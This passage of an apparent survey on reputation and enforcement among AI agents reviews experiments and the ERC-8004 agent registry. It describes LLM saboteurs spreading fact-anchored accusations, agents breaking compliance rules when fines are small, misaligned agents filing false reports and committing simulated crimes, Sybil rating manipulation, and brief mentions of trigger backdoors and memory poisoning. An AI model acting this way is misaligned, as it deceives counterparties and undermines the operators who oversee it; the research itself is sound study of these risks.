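Ng and Shen modelled this condition on RepuNet and credit RepuNet's results to link-cutting, which its experiments never tested separately.

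The contrast between RepuNet and *CoopEval* is even harder to interpret. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents cooperated 93% of the time in RepuNet and about 41% with plain records in *CoopEval*. RepuNet's agents could choose their partners, but they also gossiped and met repeatedly, half were instructed to be altruistic, and they ran on a different model. Any of these differences could have raised cooperation.

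### Prevention and punishment

Ng and Shen conclude that preventing defection works better than punishing it. Mediation protects even a defector's first would-be victim, because the exchange happens on both sides or not at all. Mediation does not depend on anyone's record, so newcomers can trade safely.

Complaints and sanctions work only if victims pay to use them. An agent that cheats on a one-for-one swap keeps a unit that it can exchange for something worth 3, so a fine of 5 deters cheating only if victims successfully complain about at least 60% of such cases. A justified complaint earned the victim a profit of 2, but Ng and Shen report that the fee and the fines for false complaints discouraged agents from complaining, and defectors rarely faced a case. Sanctions gave victims nothing back, so agents left others to pay for them. Both markets were already far behind before the defectors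 arrived, so letting defectors escape cannot fully explain the markets' low totals.

Agents used the mediator for 58% of their trades. In the other trades, honest agents never cheated each other. Ng and Shen think the option of mediation discouraged cheating even when nobody used it, but agents may have skipped the mediator with partners they already trusted. Agents also had instructions to delegate when a partner had cheated before, and an example of a sound mediator design, both of which may have helped.

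Contracts did best in *CoopEval*, but in the market they did worse than communication alone. Players in *CoopEval* agreed on one contract that applied to the whole game, whereas agents in the market had to propose and sign a separate contract for each trade. Agents using contracts in the market completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 with communication alone, and broke 21% of the contracts that came due. Enforcement that works well in principle can therefore prevent more trades than it protects.

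Contracts can also redistribute wealth in unintended ways. In *CoopEval*'s public goods game, contracts brought the group 88% of the way to full cooperation, yet Claude earned 0.85 on average, less than the 1 it would have had if everyone had defected. That average varied widely between runs.

Mediation has a narrower use than its scores suggest. The market's mediator could guarantee delivery because the software controlled all the goods and every unit was identical. It could not guarantee that advice was sound or that a program was free of bugs, so someone still has to judge that kind of work, and a record of past work remains useful.

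### Accusations that nobody can check

Ng and Shen then tried to break the mediated market. They replaced the programmed defectors with saboteurs that still cheated in every trade but used a language model to write their messages and choose their votes. They rewrote the saboteurs' instructions six times, learning from each failure.

Generic lies did little damage, because honest agents checked them against the public record of trades. The last version used facts instead. Suppose Ana and Ben have traded fairly for many rounds. A saboteur reminds Ana of one of their trades and adds that Ben has been saving his best offers for someone else. Ana can confirm that the trade took place, which makes the message seem well informed. But she cannot see Ben's private negotiations, so she cannot disprove the claim about his motives.

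The saboteurs sent 1,099 such messages and 766 bait offers, which wasted the goods and attention of anyone who accepted them. The total utility of honest agents fell by 13%, from 1,556 to 1,350, but never became negative. Honest agents who still trusted each other could continue to trade through the mediator.

The two tactics ran together, so their effects cannot be separated. The 13% loss could also be partly chance if results vary widely between single runs. The first and crudest version of the attack instead raised honest agents' utility by 14%, which Ng and Shen attribute to the saboteurs adding to the supply of trades. Trades between honest agents are more direct evidence of broken trust. They fell by 28.5%, from 1,912 to 1,367, in the 50 rounds after the first saboteurs arrived.

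The mediator could not prevent this harm because it protects only the trades agents choose to make. A score based on completed trades would not have changed, since Ben had delivered every time. The accusation affects Ana's private trust. Agents can defend themselves by comparing reports with their own experience, as Zhu and colleagues' agents did, but this works only for claims about conduct they can observe. A designer could keep claims about motive out of the formal record, but agents could still make them in private messages.

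### Knowing whom to trust and failing to agree

Agents can also judge each other correctly without benefiting from it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five parties negotiated over a series of 20 projects. Each deal settled five issues, such as budget and location, with four options for each. Every party had private preferences and a minimum it should accept. A proposal passed if four of the five parties, including the proposer, supported it. If no proposal passed within 15 rounds, the game ended without a deal.

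One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. The other four were honest, but one or two of them had instructions to bargain hard. In every game, at least one deal met the minimum requirements of all four honest parties.

After each game, every party scored the others from 0 to 1 and carried only these scores into the next game. The researchers compared three scoring methods. In the first, the model counted good and bad conduct, and software turned the counts into a Beta score. In the second, the model followed a rubric with five measures of obstruction. In the third, it chose its own criteria. Each condition covered ten series of games.

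The main analysis covers Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast in their reasoning modes. By the fifth game with two hard bargainers, honest parties gave the blocker their lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments. The best method differed between the models, but the Beta score identified the blocker at least 89% of the time with both.

But the scores alone did not significantly raise either model's agreement rate. The researchers then added instructions on how to use trust when proposing and voting. The table shows how often Grok agents reached agreement in the games with one hard bargainer. Without scores, the rate was 45.5%.

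| | Beta score | Rubric | Own criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, no guidance | 35.5% | 37.0% | 45.0% |
| The same scores, with guidance | 66.0% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| Guidance from the start | 68.5% | 58.0% | 68.5% |

The second row is the most informative. Sarker and colleagues saved the scores that agents had formed without guidance and gave them to agents with guidance. The information was identical, so the gain of 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points must come from using it better. They define the "trust–agreement gap" as the difference between the best agreement rate a model could reach with its existing scores, under any instructions, and the rate it reaches. The gain is a minimum estimate of that gap, because better instructions might raise agreement further.

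Guidance raised agreement less when the scores carried no real information. Agreement was 49.0% when every score was fixed at 0.5 and 55.5% when the scores were random, and neither differed significantly from the 45.5% baseline. Part of the 23-point gain from guidance and the agents' own criteria may therefore come from the guidance itself, but the 13-point advantage over random scores was statistically significant.

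With two hard bargainers, adding guidance to the same scores raised the Grok agents' agreement rate by only 3.5 to 8 points, and these gains were not statistically significant. Gemini often identified the blocker more accurately than Grok, but guidance changed its agreement rate by no more than 4 points in either direction.

The voting rule explains many of the failures. A deal could pass with one vote against it, and the blocker usually cast that vote, so every honest party had to vote yes. In the games with two hard bargainers, about 90% of Gemini's failures with trust scores included a deal that all four honest parties could have accepted but that the blocker and one hard bargainer rejected. For Grok, the share was up to 48%.

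These holdouts usually knew who the blocker was, but they recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the blocker's rejection made their own vote decisive. Some reasoned that the deal would fail anyway, and others held out for better terms. With guidance, Grok's hard bargainers more often accepted because they expected the blocker to keep voting no.

The parties could not expel the blocker, and expulsion alone might not have been enough. If the remaining four still all had to agree, any one of them could block a deal. A rule that required only three of those four to agree would have let the deal pass.

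## A public registry for AI agents: ERC-8004 and disposable identities

The language-model agents in these experiments could not escape a bad record by changing their names. On an open network, an agent's operator can drop the old name and register a new one, a tactic called whitewashing. Whitewashing is a particular problem for ERC-8004, a proposed standard for recording the identities and reputations of AI agents on a blockchain (a public ledger that no single company controls).

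De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first version of *ERC-8004* in August 2025. According to a developers' guide by Singh (2026), the proposal came from people at MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. They wanted agents from different organisations to be able to find and hire each other without already trusting each other. The contracts, programs that run on the blockchain, went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. In October 2026, *AgentValve* (2026) still described ERC-8004 as a proposed standard.

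### Three registries

The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a registration file. The file contains the agent's name, a description and the web addresses where other software can reach the agent. The owner can transfer the token, and the agent's record goes with it.

The reputation registry holds feedback from clients, and the validation registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks. An agent's owner chooses a validator to check a piece of work, and the validator responds with a number from 0 to 100. The validator might rerun the job, with a deposit at risk if it lies, or check a cryptographic proof. Because the owner chooses the validator, its approval means little unless clients have their own reasons to trust the validator.

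The rules on who may leave feedback have loosened. In the first version, an agent that accepted a task also authorised the client to rate it. A later version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* page kept this rule, with a warning that it only partly prevented spam because an agent could authorise its own accomplices. The contracts now in use have dropped it. Any address can rate an agent except those of its owner and authorised operators, and the reviewer does not have to show that it hired the agent (Xiong, Li and colleagues, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026).

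For each piece of feedback, the contract stores a number, how many decimal places it has, up to two labels called tags, and whether the reviewer has withdrawn the feedback. Withdrawn feedback stays visible. The reviewer can also link to a file with details such as a proof of payment, but the contract does not check them. Anyone can respond to the feedback, for example to show that the agent gave a refund.

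ERC-8004 does not define an official score. Its contract can average feedback, but whoever requests the average has to specify which reviewers to include. The designers expected other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. Quicknode (2026), which runs a website for browsing the registry, calculates its score only from values between 0 and 100 whose main tag looks like a rating. Another service could calculate a different score from the same feedback. ERC-8004 therefore standardises how clients report their observations, and leaves judgment and decisions about access to others.

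### One job, from registration to feedback

Suppose a firm runs a translation agent, and another company's agent needs a document translated.

1. The firm registers its agent and publishes the registration file.
2. The client agent finds the file, reads the feedback and decides by its own rule whether to hire the translator.
3. For a small job, the client can pay through x402, a system launched in May 2025 that lets software pay in digital dollars as part of an ordinary web request. For a larger one, it can use ERC-8183, an escrow standard proposed in February 2026, and lock the payment in a contract.
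4. The translator delivers its work. If the payment is in escrow, an evaluator chosen for the job either accepts the work, which releases the money, or rejects it, which returns the money to the client.
5. The client posts a rating and can attach the payment record as evidence.

With x402 alone, a client that receives a bad translation has already paid. Escrow protects the client but makes both sides depend on the evaluator. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the translator could bribe the evaluator, or that one person could secretly control both the translator and the evaluator.

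A program can replace the evaluator if the answer is easy to check. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) tested this with jobs whose answer was a document's digital fingerprint, which the evaluating contract could calculate itself. The contract could not check a translation this way. The paper also tested late decisions. Under the basic escrow contract, an evaluator can still release the money after the deadline if nobody has triggered the refund, so the outcome can depend on which transaction goes through first.

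### How much of the feedback is real

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on the three networks up to 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry in use on any of them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
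| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registered agents appear to be placeholders. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David counted the agents on Ethereum up to 9 June and found that about 95% had no recorded client. Few of the ratings came from other agents. Readers objected that much of the agents' work may leave no trace on the blockchain, so the figures are better evidence that clients make little use of the registry than that agents do little work.

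Feedback without evidence may still be genuine, because a real client may not bother to attach any. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of digital-dollar payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback, so that is the largest share that can have come from reviewers who paid through x402 in digital dollars. Some of the others may have paid in another way or used a free service.

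Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by tracing where each reviewer's wallet got its first money and flagging groups with a common source. A shared source alone is weak evidence, because an exchange or a platform that pays its users' fees may fund many unrelated people. But in the largest groups, reviewers worked through long lists of agents and gave them the same few scores with the same tags, which looks automated. Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

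Even honest ratings are hard to combine. Reviewers use the same field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and sums of money, so a 4 under the tag "review" may be close to perfect or close to zero. Some comments also aren't about a job the agent did. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows an agent that received 80 points for the way "they've standardized agent interactions".

The contract's plain average is also very easy to manipulate. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000, which the contract would accept, could bring that average down to 0. Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would help, but an attacker could still submit several perfect ones. To raise an average *m* over *n* ratings to a target *τ*, the attacker needs

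*k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 would need four more to reach 90. The median agent needed only one, at a cost of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. The median agent on Base had received about 70 cents through x402, 259 times the cost of the attack.

Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales for each tag, a median instead of an average, proof that the reviewer paid for a job and a limit on each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Proof of payment would exclude nearly all the current feedback, but accomplices could still stage jobs, as they could stage sales on eBay. Xiong and colleagues also suggest weighting ratings by the amount paid, but accomplices can send the same money back and forth. The researchers further suggest that reviewers put down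 a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes the rating. That would make lying more expensive, but someone would have to settle the disputes.

### What free names cost honest newcomers

Even if all the feedback were honest, a cheat with a bad record could register again under a new identity. Registering costs little, and one transaction on Ethereum registered 182 agents. Clients therefore cannot tell an honest newcomer from a cheat who has come back.

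Friedman and Resnick studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). They concluded that people can still cooperate if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members, but that this has an unavoidable social cost. Van Deursen explains their model in seminar slides of the same title.

In each round, players meet in random pairs. They earn 1 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, a share *α* of the players leaves for good and the same number of newcomers arrives.

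If names are permanent, everyone can treat newcomers well and punish a cheat in the next round. This punishment fails if new names are free, because a player can defect, earn 2 instead of 1, and return under a new name to be treated as well as before. To prevent this, established players have to treat newcomers worse. Under the dues convention, an established player who meets a newcomer defects with probability *q*, and the newcomer has to cooperate anyway.

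If *α* is 0.1, a tenth of the players are new in each round. A newcomer has a 90% chance of meeting an established player, who defects with probability *q*. Defection lowers the newcomer's earnings by 2, so a newcomer expects to earn 1 − 1.8*q*. An established player earns 1 extra by exploiting a newcomer, and so expects to earn 1 + 0.1*q*. Starting again under a new name therefore lowers a player's expected earnings by 1.9*q*.

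A player who cheats gains 1 now and has a 90% chance of still being there in the next round to take that loss. Cheating brings no net gain if 0.9 × 1.9*q* ≥ 1, so *q* must be at least 0.585. Established players then have to exploit newcomers in almost three out of five meetings.

| | Permanent names | Free names |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's first round | 1 | −0.05 |
| Each later round | 1 | 1.06 |
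| Ten rounds, the average stay | 10 | 9.47 |

When the convention works, nobody tries to whitewash, so every newcomer who is exploited is honest. Those who stay recover most of their loss by exploiting later newcomers, but those who leave after one round recover nothing. If the population is large and mistakes are rare, the community as a whole loses *α*/(2 − *α*) of what it could earn. That is 5% here and 14% if a quarter of the players are new in each round. According to Van Deursen's slides, other conventions can do only slightly better.

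A fee for each new name can replace the dues. In the example, a fee of 1.11 would be enough, because a cheat has a 90% chance of paying it. Newcomers could then trade normally from the start, and if the fees went back to the players, the community would lose nothing. However, a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out honest newcomers who are poor. Returning the fees to the players also gives them a reason to stay too long.

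In Friedman and Resnick's other solution, an intermediary issues each person one name that can never be replaced. Using that name shows that a person has something to lose, and everyone can refuse to deal with people who use ordinary names. The intermediary doesn't reveal who holds which name, and a cryptographic method called blind signatures reduces how much people have to trust the intermediary.

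ERC-8004 has no such names. A client who ignored the flagged reviewers would find no usable feedback for most of the rated agents on Base and BNB Smart Chain, so even an agent with a long history of good work could look like a newcomer.

### Cheating after building a good record

Once an agent has built a reputation, it has more to lose by cheating, but clients also trust it with more money. Gatta and colleagues model the agent's choice of whether to cheat. An agent's record has a score *F* and a depth *M*, which measures how much evidence supports the score. The volume of business the agent attracts, *v*(*F*, *M*), depends on both.

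An honest agent earns a fee *f* per unit of business and chooses how much effort *q* to put into quality. A cheat takes a share *θ* of the current business, pays *κ*^R to start again and returns with a much worse record. It may also forfeit a deposit, which is a share *κ*^S of the volume. The agent discounts each future period by a factor *β*. Cheating pays if

(*θ* − *κ*^S)*v* − *κ*^R + *βV*(*R*) > *fv* − *c*^o(*κ*^S*v*) + max[−*c*(*q*) + *βV*(*T*)]

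The left side is the value of cheating, which includes the money taken and the future value *V* of the agent's resulting poor record *R*. The right side is the value of honesty. It starts with today's fees and subtracts the cost *c*^o of locking money in a deposit. The agent then chooses the effort *q* that best balances the cost of quality, *c*(*q*), against the future value of the improved record *T*.

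The condition is much simpler if records change so slowly that they can be treated as fixed. Without a deposit, an agent that would be honest after restarting should cheat if

*θv* − *κ*^R + *βfv*_reset/(1 − *β*) > *fv*/(1 − *β*)

One of the paper's cases sets *θ* = 0.7, *f* = 0.06, *κ*^R = 0.05 and *β* = 0.9. An agent with the best possible record gets a volume of 1, and a restarted agent gets 0.01. The last two columns of the table add a deposit of 10% of the volume, which costs 0.03 per period for each unit of money locked up.

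| Volume *v* | Cheat, no deposit | Stay honest, no deposit | Cheat, 10% deposit | Stay honest, 10% deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.120 | 0.075 | 0.114 |
| 0.4 | 0.235 | 0.240 | 0.195 | 0.228 |
| 0.8 | 0.515 | 0.480 | 0.435 | 0.456 |

Without a deposit, the agent stays honest while its record is modest and cheats once its volume exceeds about 0.45. Cheating yields 0.7 per unit of business, while honest work yields only 0.06/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6 in present and future fees. The cost of restarting does not grow with the business, so it outweighs this difference only when the volume is small.

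If the agent is more patient, with *β* at 0.95, each unit is worth 1.2 in fees, and cheating is unprofitable at any volume. Whether a better record makes an agent safer therefore depends on how much the agent values future business. An operator who plans to shut the agent down next month may value future business very little.

This calculation assumes that a restarted agent never rebuilds its record, so it understates the appeal of cheating when agents can recover quickly. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically. The point at which cheating becomes worthwhile was almost the same as in the simple version when records changed by 0.1% per period, but the difference grew as records changed faster.

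They also show that cheating is more tempting if an agent can keep part of its old record. A plain average has this flaw when ratings are limited to 0–100. An agent with 1,000 perfect ratings that cheats one client and gets a zero still averages 99.9, so it doesn't need a new name.

### What a deposit changes

In the table, a 10% deposit makes honesty the better choice at every volume. With a volume of 0.8, the agent locks up 0.08 and loses it if it cheats. But someone has to detect the cheating and take the deposit. If this happened only half the time, the value of cheating would rise from 0.435 to 0.475, and cheating would again be the better choice. ERC-8004 does not provide for deposits from agents that do the work, and leaves any penalties for dishonest validators to other systems.

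A deposit also costs agents that never cheat, because they can't use the money for anything else. An agent that attracts more business has to lock up more of it. A deposit of 10% cuts the honest agent's profit per unit from 0.06 to 0.057, and a deposit of 30% cuts it to 0.051. Improving its record then adds less profit, so the agent has less reason to pay for better quality. Gatta and colleagues prove that raising the required deposit never makes an always-honest agent put in more effort, and may make it put in less.

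They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating, which is about 8% of the volume in this example. Paying interest on deposits, or accepting assets with few other uses, would also reduce the cost to honest agents. A fixed deposit would not grow with the agent's business, so it would avoid the effect on effort, but it would become too small to deter an agent that handled large sums.

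In the simplified model, a larger deposit never leads an agent to cheat if it would have stayed honest with a smaller one. This result assumes that locking up a unit of money costs less than the fee on a unit of business. If the cost of the deposit used up the whole fee, honest work would no longer be profitable, and raising the deposit might encourage cheating. Gatta and colleagues leave that case for later work.

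### Records built on easy tasks

An agent can also get an excellent record honestly by avoiding difficult work, as Tomašev and colleagues pointed out. Suppose agents A and B both succeed at 99% of easy jobs, but A succeeds at 60% of hard jobs and B at 85%. A accepts 980 easy jobs and 20 hard ones, while B accepts 200 easy jobs and 800 hard ones.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate over all jobs | 98.2% | 87.8% |
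| Success rate on hard jobs | 60% | 85% |
| Beta score from hard jobs only | 0.59 | 0.85 |

A client with a hard job who looks only at the overall rate will choose the wrong agent. B also loses business because it accepted hard jobs, so its operator has a reason to refuse them.

Separate records for different kinds of job would fix this, and ERC-8004's tags make them possible. But reviewers choose the tags freely, and no rule defines which jobs count as hard. Tomašev and colleagues list characteristics that could help define the categories, such as a job's complexity, how easily someone can check the result, and whether a mistake can be undone.

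They also use these characteristics to decide how much trust a task needs. If a result is easy to check, like a formal mathematical proof, the client can hire an agent it doesn't trust. Open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or expensive supervision. Actions that cannot be undone, such as deleting a database, call for stricter limits on what the agent may do.

ERC-8004 offers a similar range of options. It suggests that client feedback may be enough for ordering a pizza, while a medical diagnosis needs something stronger, such as an independent validator that runs the job again. Clients most need an agent's reputation when they cannot easily check its work, but this also makes their own ratings less reliable. Running a research task again may produce a different answer without showing which one is right.

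### AgentCity: tying agents to their owners

Another approach is to make identities harder to abandon. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a blockchain economy in which every agent is tied to a responsible human. Rewards and penalties go to that person, so replacing the agent does not remove them.

AgentCity requires agents to put down a minimum deposit and compete for tasks partly on reputation. Recent results count more towards the reputation score, so an agent that performs badly gradually loses work even if no human steps in. The system can also halt an agent's work automatically if it detects something suspicious. Agents write the rules for individual tasks, but only humans can change the minimum deposit, the reputation formula and the thresholds for halting work. This prevents agents from voting to relax the standards that apply to them.

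The link to an owner would also make a minimum score for access more effective. When agents can change names freely, an excluded agent can return as a newcomer if newcomers start above the minimum. If newcomers start below it, honest ones are shut out too, unless the system gives them trial tasks or accepts a deposit instead. If each agent's owner is known, the system can also exclude the owner's next agent and still admit genuine newcomers.

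This works only if the owner on record is the person who controls the agent. In AgentCity, a software agent called the Registrar links agents to people, and the design assumes the Registrar can be trusted. A banned owner who persuades a friend to register the next agent could still get back in. Linking agents to people also removes the anonymity that Friedman and Resnick's irreplaceable names would preserve.

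## When the model behind an agent's name changes

Tying an agent to its owner makes a bad record harder to escape, but the owner can still replace the model running under the agent's name. Suppose Penny, a purchasing agent, has handled 200 orders without breaking a rule, and its owner then switches it to a cheaper language model. Penny keeps the same name, owner and 200 good ratings.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, put twelve models in this job, under the same name. Penny had to buy toner from one of five vendors and had instructions to keep costs down. An environmental regulation favoured certified vendors, but the cheapest of these charged $5,200, compared with $2,800 for the cheapest uncertified one. Across all the tests, the share of choices that complied ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model. The table shows how often three of the models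 chose a certified vendor:

| What the prompt said about the regulation | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Mistral Small 3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| It requires certified vendors | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| The same, with a $2,400 fine and an unlikely audit | 100% | 84% | 34% |
| It covers purchases of this size | 100% | 72% | 40% |
| It is optional, but a $7,200 fine is likely | 100% | 100% | 18% |

If Penny moves from Qwen to Gemini and every prompt says "requires", the old record still predicts the next order correctly. If the prompts also mention the small fine, Penny goes from a perfect record to complying about a third of the time. Clients who see only the ratings cannot tell which case applies.

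New instructions can have the same effect as a new model. Gemini's compliance fell from 100% to 40% when the prompt merely mentioned the regulation. New tools also leave a gap in an agent's record. If Penny used to only recommend vendors and can now pay them, its record contains no evidence about how it handles money.

Old evidence is still useful for judging whatever has not changed. If the operator has always refunded mistakes promptly, it will probably continue to do so. But Penny's past choices mostly reflect the old model, so ratings of other agents that use the new model in similar jobs may be a better guide to its future ones. Okamoto and colleagues found that neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of how they trained their models predicted compliance, so the operator would have to test the new model in the job.

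### The argument that reputation cannot work

Hu and colleagues go much further, arguing that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to language-model agents because four features of these agents break its eight preconditions. The table groups the preconditions by the part of a reputation system that needs them, a grouping that is not in their paper.

| Precondition | Part | Features said to break it |
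|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity: old ratings still refer to the same agent | Observation | Replaceable parts, easy copying |
| Observability: others can see or hear about its conduct | Observation | Replaceable parts, shifting persona |
| Behavioural continuity: past conduct predicts future conduct | Judgment | Replaceable parts, shifting persona |
| Memory: both the community and the agent remember | Judgment for the community, access for the agent | Detachable memory, easy copying |
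| Iteration: the same agent comes back for more dealings | Access | Replaceable parts, shifting persona |
| Sanction sensitivity: losing reputation is costly to the agent | Access | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Costly identity: a new name is expensive | Access | Replaceable parts, easy copying |
| Social learning: others see the penalty and adjust | Access | Detachable memory, easy copying |

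An agent combines a model, instructions, tools, a memory store and the code that connects them, and its operator can change any of these without notice. A registered name doesn't show which of these parts are in use. ERC-8004 attaches an agent's record to a blockchain address, so the record remains even if the operator replaces every part.

A model's character depends on its prompt and can drift during long conversations. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues cite, giving a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. Researchers have also trained models that behave well until a particular trigger appears. A record of such a model's behaviour before the trigger would be a misleading guide to its behaviour afterwards, even if nobody had changed the agent.

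**Detachable memory.** Using a model does not change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Any lesson from a punishment therefore has to be kept in the current conversation or in external memory, which the operator can erase. Attackers can also plant false memories there, and one method succeeded 98.2% of the time. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail" in which an agent reads that it has been punished. The agent may write something contrite, but the lesson is lost when the conversation is reset.

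An operator can replace a punished agent with an identical copy in seconds. Someone else can also imitate a trusted agent's behaviour and sell the imitation under another name, perhaps after modifying it.

Hu and colleagues compare rating an agent whose underlying model changes to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose distinct personality states may have separate memories. Courts have never settled whether to hold each state responsible or the person as a whole. They add that an agent doesn't even have a single body, as such a person does.

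They conclude that designers should set limits in advance instead of rating and punishing agents afterwards. They want to tie an agent's identity cryptographically to its configuration, check its actions continuously against a declared specification, and restrict or shut it down automatically if it deviates. Any change to the configuration would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation.

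That last step weakens the conclusion, because an agent must have a reputation before that reputation can be reset. The proposal better fits the narrower claim that an agent's record should not carry over when its configuration changes.

### Prediction without deterrence

The argument claims both that an agent's record no longer predicts its conduct and that sanctions no longer deter it. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, drivers use breakdown records to choose cars, even though the threat of a bad review has no effect on how a car runs.

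Some features that make agents harder to deter also make them easier to predict. A model with fixed weights cannot learn from a penalty, but for the same reason its behaviour is less likely to change between updates. Deleting one misbehaving agent is pointless when it can be copied. But if a thousand copies share a configuration, clients collect evidence about it a thousand times as fast, and a ban on the configuration would cover all of them.

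In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) provide evidence that a record can be useful without reforming anyone. They simulated competing marketing agents, competing chatbots and a shared fishery. Half of the agents were misaligned, either through their prompts or through training on unrelated bad examples such as insecure code. Agents could report each other for breaking rules. When every report led to removal, the agents trained on bad examples filed false reports against their competitors, and in two of the three settings honest agents disappeared almost as fast as dishonest ones.

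The most consistent remedy gave each reporter a reliability score:

(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

Here *v* is the number of the reporter's reports that a checker confirmed, *f* is the number the checker rejected, and *k* sets how severely false reports count. With *k* = 3, a reporter with ten confirmed and two rejected reports scores 12/22, or 0.55. After two more rejections its score falls to 0.28, but it would be 0.71 if every report counted equally. Reports from agents with low scores were less likely to trigger a check, so they gradually lost their effect.

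This method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and attacker. It worked by removing offenders, but Ye and Steinhardt did not measure whether the threat of removal improved agents' behaviour. Each agent kept the same model throughout the 15 rounds, so past reports had a reasonable chance of predicting later ones.

### Who has to feel the loss?

Hu and colleagues argue that sensitivity to sanctions depends on having a body. They cite brain studies in which social exclusion activated a region also involved in physical pain. They answer the objection that companies have reputations but no bodies by noting that sanctions on a company hurt people. Shareholders lose money, employees lose jobs and executives may be prosecuted.

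This is a good answer, but it implies that the thing with the reputation need not suffer, as long as someone who controls it responds to the loss. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, either the agent or whoever controls it can decide to cheat. If Penny loses customers after the switch, its operator can restore the old model, whether or not Penny registers any loss.

The policy itself can also respond. The simple learning agents in the donation game changed their behaviour when their rewards changed, and this did not depend on whether they could suffer. A program that compares the gain from cheating with the future business at risk would be deterred too.

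Hu and colleagues accept that operators can be held responsible for today's commercial services. They expect this to become harder as agents hire other agents, because the person at the end of the chain may take the blame for decisions they barely understood or controlled. An agent may even earn its own running costs and have no owner to punish. This is a strong objection to relying on owners in those cases, but it depends on a forecast of how common they will become.

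Hu and colleagues also argue that better models won't solve the problem. More stable training may reduce shifts in persona, but it won't stop an operator from replacing the model. Models that keep learning during use might remember sanctions, but their behaviour would then change continuously, which makes old evidence less useful. They reply to the objection that people change too by saying that nobody can copy a person, restore an earlier version of them or silently put someone else in their place.

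### Do sanctions change what agents do?

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested punishment in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on the same Grok model. Agents could work, talk and vote, and also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. Victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere. If the report was proven, the offender lost Influence, a score that determined its pay.

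The experiment compared two kinds of proof over five pairs of two-day runs. In one condition, proof succeeded about as often as police in New South Wales take legal action over such crimes. In the other, every action left a signed record, so any accurate report could be proven.

| | Ordinary proof | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Reports proven | 21 | 36 |
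| Sanctions followed by another crime by the same agent | 18 of 21 | 31 of 36 |
| Crimes against agents that had reported one | 15 | 17 |

Offenders typically committed another crime one game hour after a sanction, which was their next turn. These figures mostly describe one agent, Anchor, which received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict, not as a drawback.

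Another, simpler explanation for why sanctions failed is that the expected penalty was smaller than the gain. The researchers roughly calculated that an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of Influence and that a proven report took away 210. Only about a third of crimes were reported, so the expected loss was 69 points even if every report was proven. Even an agent that cared only about Influence would have kept offending. The penalty would have outweighed the gain only if victims and witnesses had reported more than 38% of these crimes.

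The other nine agents committed 28 crimes under ordinary proof and 11 with the signed record, so the threat may have deterred agents with no instruction to fight. But the prompts for the signed record also told agents that a reported crime was always proven, while those for ordinary proof told them only that it might be. The researchers cannot tell whether the proof itself or the announcement led to fewer crimes.

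Reporting also exposed the reporters, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues interpret the crimes against them as retribution. Some of those crimes might have happened anyway, because many reporters were victims the offender had already singled out. But a system that publishes who complained gives an offender a list of targets, much as eBay's early system showed sellers which buyers to punish.

Other experiments suggest that the response to penalties depends on the model. In the tests by Okamoto and colleagues, adding a small fine to a firm rule lowered compliance in seven of the twelve models, while the other five still complied every time. The fine was no larger than the price difference between the cheapest certified and uncertified vendors, and an audit was unlikely, so breaking the rule was cheaper. Some models therefore do respond to penalties, but they treat a weak one as a price. Mistral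 chose certified vendors more often when the rule was optional but carried a large, likely fine than when the prompt only mentioned the rule. Deterrence theory would predict this, although the wording changed along with the fine.

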